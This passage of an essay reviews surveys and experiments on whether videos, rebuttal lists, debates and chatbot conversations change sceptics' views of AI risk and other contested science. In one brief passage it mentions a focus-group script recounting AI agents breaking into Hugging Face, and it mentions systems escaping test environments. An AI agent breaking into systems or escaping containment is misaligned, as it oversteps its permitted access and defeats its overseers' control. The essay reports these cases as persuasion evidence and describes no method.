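One commenter suggested asking people how much the material had changed their minds. Noah Wilson did something similar in a small pilot study, giving 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned. Wilson hadn't asked them beforehand, so they had to remember how concerned they had been and report any change to a researcher who plainly hoped to find one. Twenty of them were his friends and relatives. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked people for an estimate before and after and calculated the difference themselves, and only 33% moved up. The people and materials were different, but the way Wilson asked the question makes it very easy to claim a change.

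The closest thing to a survey of video viewers dates from December 2022. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each watched a video or read an article about AI risk. Georgiadis reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and that videos raised it more than articles did.

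These people were a better test than the Harvard audience because they started out far less worried. Only about 7% had named AI when asked for three events that could cause human extinction. But most were probably new to the subject rather than sceptical of it. They also answered the same question twice in one sitting, with a warning about AI in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped for.

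The nonprofit repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*. The nonprofit suggests that trusted outlets persuade people better, which would favour appearances on channels that viewers already trust. Its figures give this only mixed support, since the largest rise came from an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, but another *Time* article tied for the smallest.

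### How to survey a video's viewers

No newer public survey appears to have measured sceptics' views before and after they watched a safety creator's video. AI in Context released a video about Soares's book in the same month as his Harvard talk. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the video asked whether anyone had tested it on an audience, and nobody replied.

To survey viewers of Miles's 2020 video, a researcher would first need to find people who hold the dismissals it answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 26% of respondents disagreed with the statement later used at Harvard. At that rate, finding 400 sceptics would mean questioning about 1,540 people. The invitation shouldn't mention AI, just as Gates's emails didn't mention risk, and the researcher should pay people to watch so that those who aren't curious about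 the subject also take part.

When a researcher picks people for their sceptical answers, some of them will have clicked carelessly or been in an unusually dismissive mood. If that was true of 40 of the 400, those 40 may give a different answer next time whatever they watch, and the video will appear to have changed the minds of a tenth of the sceptics. The researcher can reduce this error by asking everyone twice before the video, a week or so apart, and keeping only those who give the sceptical answer both times.

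People should estimate P(doom) by a stated year and be free to enter any number. The lowest range at Harvard was "under 5%", so a sceptic who went from 0.1% to 4% would have shown no change. People should also say how far they agree with each dismissal, in case they give up one and fall back on another. A few of the dismissals should be ones that Miles doesn't answer. If agreement with those falls just as much, viewers are probably trying to please the researcher.

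The researcher must also keep track of people who stop watching. If 400 sceptics start the video, 200 finish it and 40 of those change their minds, the creator could claim a success rate of 20%, but the video persuaded only 10% of the sceptics who started it.

People should answer the questions again immediately after the video, a month later and six months later. The immediate answers show whether they followed the argument, and the later ones show whether its effect lasted. Most people may still respond after a long delay, since 95% of the researchers in Gates's study did when contacted again.

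Over six months, however, the news will also change people's minds. Between the Existential Risk Observatory's two surveys, the share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. The second survey had no Dutch participants, which may explain some of the rise, but ChatGPT had also become famous in the meantime. A creator whose video came out that winter could easily have attributed the rise to the video. The researcher therefore needs a comparison group of similar sceptics who answer the same questions on the same dates but watch something else. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a design that partly meets this need, in which people answer a survey, read one of several versions of a briefing and answer again. This is an experiment if the researcher assigns the versions at random.

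## Experiments on answering doubts and false beliefs

Random assignment separates the effect of a video from the kind of person who chooses to watch it. Suppose a researcher recruits 400 sceptics and tosses a coin for each, so that about 200 watch a video answering dismissals and the rest watch one about volcanoes. Curious people, careless clickers and newspaper readers end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If 60 people in the first group and 44 in the second have dropped a dismissal a month later, the best estimate is that the video changed 16 minds. In a survey without a comparison group, like the one at Harvard, the researcher would have attributed all 60 changes to the video.

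Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment on a video by Miles or Shapira. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, vaccines and climate change, and from a few tests of short messages about AI risk.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

AI chatbots are good at talking people out of conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults to find out why. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. An AI model condensed this into one statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then talked to the AI and rated the statement again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was at least 50.

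The first experiment, with 1,290 people, compared an ordinary conversation with versions that each changed one feature.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: the AI argues with facts and reasons | 10.9 points |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI has instructions to be as brief as it can | 13.8 points |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | 11.9 points |
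| Participants hear that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version did detectably worse than the ordinary one. Two further versions, in which the researchers measured belief differently, made no detectable difference either. In the ordinary version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, so the average participant still thought the theory was probably true. But about one in six of those who started above 50 ended below it.

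The second experiment, with 903 people, added a comparison group who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Their belief in their theory fell by 1.4 points, against 14.6 for the people who discussed it, so careless first ratings can't explain much of the effect. A third group read a single message written for them instead of having a conversation, and their belief fell by 11.8 points.

Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half the total effect. Announcing an intention to persuade could therefore reduce the effect by a few points without the experiment detecting it. The version that failed removed reasoning as well as evidence, and the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy instead, so it can't show how well a sound argument works without evidence. Many replies to dismissals are arguments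 of that kind, including Russell's point that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

### From a chatbot to a video

Doubt about AI risk differs from belief in a conspiracy theory. Most sceptics don't allege a plot, some leading experts agree with them, and nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The dismissal most like a conspiracy theory is that companies invented the danger to sell software. Scott Alexander replies that the heads of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, which is the kind of checkable fact that the chatbot used. Recent progress also provides plenty of facts for answering "AGI is too far away". But there are no such facts about whether developers will fix the causes of early failures, and Rohin Shah's optimism partly depends on their doing so. If the chatbot result applies to AI risk at all, it probably applies more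 to replies to the cruder dismissals.

Unlike a video, the AI had read each person's reasons before it answered, and even the single message addressed one particular believer. A list rebuttal gives everyone the same replies. At most one of Miles's ten replies addresses a given viewer's real reason, and none does if that reason isn't on his list. Cutting the AI's answers to about half their length did no detectable harm, so short replies may also work in a list if each includes its best fact, though that is a guess about video based on written text.

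A reaction episode answers the critic's reasons, which may not be the viewer's, so it should work best on people who got their doubts from that critic.

In the debate version, the participant was one of the debaters and nobody was watching, so it is not direct evidence about live debates with an audience. He had the same role as Shapira's guests, who almost never change their minds. People may find it easier to back down in private, which would explain the contrast, although the two groups also differed in what they believed and how publicly they had said so. Shapira's video call with Claire Berlinski's readers is the format closest to the experiment, because he answered objections that each person had just raised.

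An AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on people trusting machines more than humans. In an experiment described by Tech Policy Press, everyone talked to ChatGPT, but some thought they were talking to a human expert or an ordinary person. The conversations persuaded people whichever label they saw, and 29% switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one. This is encouraging for human creators, although the participants who thought they were talking to an ordinary person were still getting ChatGPT's knowledge. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. Creators can look up evidence before recording a list rebuttal or reaction episode but have to remember it in a live debate, so the scripted formats probably have the advantage.

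People who had already heard many arguments against a theory did not differ detectably from others in how much they changed their views. But people who thought those arguments were weak changed their views less. The researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the data, so it may be a fluke. If it is real and applies to AI risk, safety creators will have more success with sceptics who haven't heard the arguments than with those like Garfinkel, who know them well and remain unconvinced.

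Creators may lose something by announcing their agenda. *Just the Facts* found no detectable disadvantage, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that people who saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive AI were harder to persuade than people who saw none. Neither experiment is a good guide to how people react to the name *Doom Debates* in a list of videos, because participants had already signed up for a study, while a YouTube viewer can scroll past.

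### Messages about AI risk

Realists often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants according to Neuroscience News. Messages about catastrophe raised people's concern about it without lowering their concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence against the simple version of the complaint, but notes that talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention. A creator can cite these experiments to answer part of the complaint, but they don't show whether hearing a reply leads viewers to give up a dismissal they already hold.

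*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more casual series of polls by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In the main round, about 500 Americans gave their P(doom), read one of eleven arguments and gave it again. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 points. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, though it did little to raise their estimates. In one of the rounds, a participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut his P(doom) from 26% to zero. If viewers are equally inconsistent, a creator can't learn much from comments that call a video convincing.

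The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter plausibly suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. The participants' average had been 24%, so the experts may have sounded reassuring.

Appeals to authority also failed to persuade conservatives in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which focus groups recorded their reactions to a script about AI risk as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as far-fetched. Most had never heard of the incident.

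Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. Still, its result and the one from AI Impacts both suggest that citing famous names is a weak reply to a dismissal. A list of eminent people who worry about AI is at least relevant to the charge that such people don't understand it, but a creator answering "we can just turn it off" would probably do better to describe a real system that got out of its test environment.

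Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so people notice a message as stark as "everyone dies" and then reject it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a strong version of this argument, since talk of catastrophe did make their participants more concerned about it. But Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages could mobilise people, and somebody can accept that AI may kill everyone and still do nothing, as Shapira says of his in-laws. Their result is a warning to campaigners, but it provides little evidence about whether replies to dismissals persuade people.

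One experiment did measure agreement with the dismissals themselves. Field asked his AI experts about statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", randomly gave each expert one of four readings, then asked again. One reading was by Russell, and another, used as a baseline, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The design is very nearly right, but dividing 111 people among four readings left fewer than 30 for each, so only a very large difference between Russell and *Wired* would have stood out from chance.

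### Answering the claim or exposing the trick

A person can refute a false claim by giving the facts or by pointing out what is wrong with the reasoning. If a man says he won't accept a vaccine until it is 100% safe, the first kind of reply describes the vaccine's safety record, and the second points out that no medical product could meet his demand. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (Till, 2025) summarises experiments in which Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch compared the two in 2019. Both worked, neither was better overall, and using both together was no better than using one.

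In six online experiments, 1,773 people heard or read a science denier talking about vaccination or climate change. Only some then got a reply from an advocate for science. The replies did not backfire, even with American conservatives, whom the denier influenced most. But they usually only reduced the denier's influence, and the audience still ended up less favourable to vaccination than before the denier spoke. The journalist Jesse Singal, writing about the experiments for the British Psychological Society, advised people not to expect too much from this kind of debunking.

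Nobody has repeated this with AI risk, but it suggests a problem for reaction episodes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a critic's talk makes people 10 points less worried and Shapira's reply wins back 6. Viewers who had already heard the talk would finish the episode 6 points more worried than before, while those who first heard it there would finish 4 points less worried. The episode would then help Shapira's cause among the critic's followers and harm it among newcomers. A list rebuttal should carry less of this risk because it gives each dismissal only a sentence or two.

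The risk may be greater still in a live debate, where the critic can also answer the reply. Schmid and Betsch thought that staying away and leaving the denier unanswered was usually the worst choice, except when the debate would not go ahead without the advocate. A safety creator therefore has good reason to accept an invitation to a show where a sceptic will speak anyway. The creator has less reason to invite a sceptic onto their own show, unless the sceptic brings followers who have already heard him.

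*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two ways to reduce a science denier's influence in a televised discussion, with 887 participants. Inviting more advocates of the science than deniers made no observable difference. If this carries over to debates about AI risk, adding a second worried guest won't help much. Warning viewers beforehand that an evenly balanced discussion can misrepresent the evidence did help, but a safety creator couldn't honestly give that warning, because experts disagree about AI risk.

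Exposing a trick also works only when the argument uses one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy used a similar method when they classed Shah's case for optimism under an "illusion", although he was making a forecast that may turn out to be right. The method is better suited to bad reasoning, such as the inference that AI is safe because an earlier scare came to nothing. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* that explaining misleading techniques to people before they encounter them reduces the techniques' influence. By analogy, Miles's video might do more for someone who has yet to hear the ten dismissals than for someone who already believes them.

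The wider evidence on correcting false beliefs about science is mixed. Chan and Albarracín pooled many experiments in 2023 and found no significant effect of corrections. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reanalysed the same data and found a significant effect under some other statistical methods. Because the result depends on the method, the average effect is probably small, though some corrections may work well.

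### Stating a dismissal in order to refute it

List rebuttals and reaction episodes both have to state a dismissal before answering it, and the answer appears to matter. In the first round of the AI Impacts polls, each argument for AI risk had counterarguments listed below it with no response. Twenty-one people lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. The difference was large, but the rounds were separate polls and the first was tiny, so something else may have caused it.

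A commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response, as a list rebuttal does. AI Impacts doesn't report a round that tried this, so it is only a reasonable guess that the response would cancel the damage. The guess also assumes that people stay for the response. In Shapira's first exchange with Martin Casado's recording, Casado speaks for nearly a minute before Shapira says anything, and more than half of Shapira's viewers leave within the first minute. Someone who left at that point might hear only the case for not worrying.

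The best evidence on lists of rebuttals comes from Skeptical Science, a website that answers more than 250 myths about climate change. In *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*, Cook, Winkler and colleagues (2026) surveyed readers who arrived from Google. Each reader rated one statement, either a myth or a fact, before and after reading a rebuttal. Before reading, 46% already gave the most accurate answer, so even a list that people find by searching draws a largely convinced audience. But some readers firmly held the opposite view, and 7.2% of those who began with an inaccurate answer switched to an accurate one.

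That figure covers only people who scrolled to the end. Of the 13,432 who answered the first question, 6,261 answered the second. If the sceptics finished at the same rate as everyone else, only about 3% of the sceptics who started went on to finish and switch. There was also no comparison group that read something else, so some people may have switched only because their first answer was careless.

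After reading the rebuttals, people believed the myths less, but they also believed the facts slightly less, and the overall gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance. Cook and colleagues compared the three most effective rebuttals with the three least effective and found that the best ones clearly explained a fact to replace the myth. Someone who watches a video rebutting a list of dismissals might similarly give up "we can just turn it off" and conclude only that nobody knows anything about AI. If the parallel holds, it is better to explain, as Miotti does, that companies often rent their data centres and nobody has a button that stops everything than to show only that the dismissal is too simple.

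Repeating a dismissal doesn't seem to strengthen belief in it enough to outweigh a decent reply. Schmid and Betsch's replies did not backfire, and belief in the myths fell among readers of Skeptical Science, although its rebuttals name the myths they answer. These experiments can't rule out that repetition weakens a reply slightly, because none compared the same reply with and without the myth. Skeptical Science's editors were concerned that repetition might make people believe a myth more, so they redesigned their pages to lead with the fact instead of the myth. Till also advises against repeating a myth. A list rebuttal loses nothing by leading with the fact, but a reaction episode can't easily do so because the recording comes first.

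### Mockery and a hostile tone

In the debate version of the chatbot experiment, the researchers changed what they told participants about the conversation but not the AI's instructions. The AI's tone probably stayed the same, so this version can't be used to judge the effect of rudeness.

Till tested hostility more directly. He randomly divided 470 German-speaking adults into five groups, four of which watched a YouTuber claim that science is a lie. Three of those four also saw critical comments from other users, which gave facts, attacked the YouTuber personally or did both. None of the comments changed the video's effect on people's attitudes, though people tended to find the factual ones more informative and trustworthy. Most participants already thought highly of science, so the insults were aimed at somebody they disagreed with. They are comparable to *Doom Debates* viewers who already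 worry about AI, and the experiment can't show how Casado's admirers feel when Shapira compares him to a racist using a coded word.

In *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, Little and Sulik (2025) tested replies to "Why are there still monkeys?", a popular jibe against evolution, on Americans who accepted or denied evolution. Some replies explained the mistake, and others turned the joke round with an analogy. Little and Sulik warn that answering a meme with a meme may be counterproductive. Safety creators like joking analogies, such as Russell's that a single astronaut would overpopulate Mars. The warning may not apply to Russell's joke, since he also explains the mistake at length, but it is more likely to apply to a clip that keeps only the joke.

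We don't yet know whether mockery drives away sceptical viewers. A title saying a critic "Bungles It" could plausibly put off the critic's admirers, but it may also attract some who want to defend him. Till asked participants to rate what they saw, but he did not measure whether an insult would make people stop watching. To find out, researchers would have to show sceptics the same episode under a mocking title and a neutral one, then count how many clicked and how long they watched.
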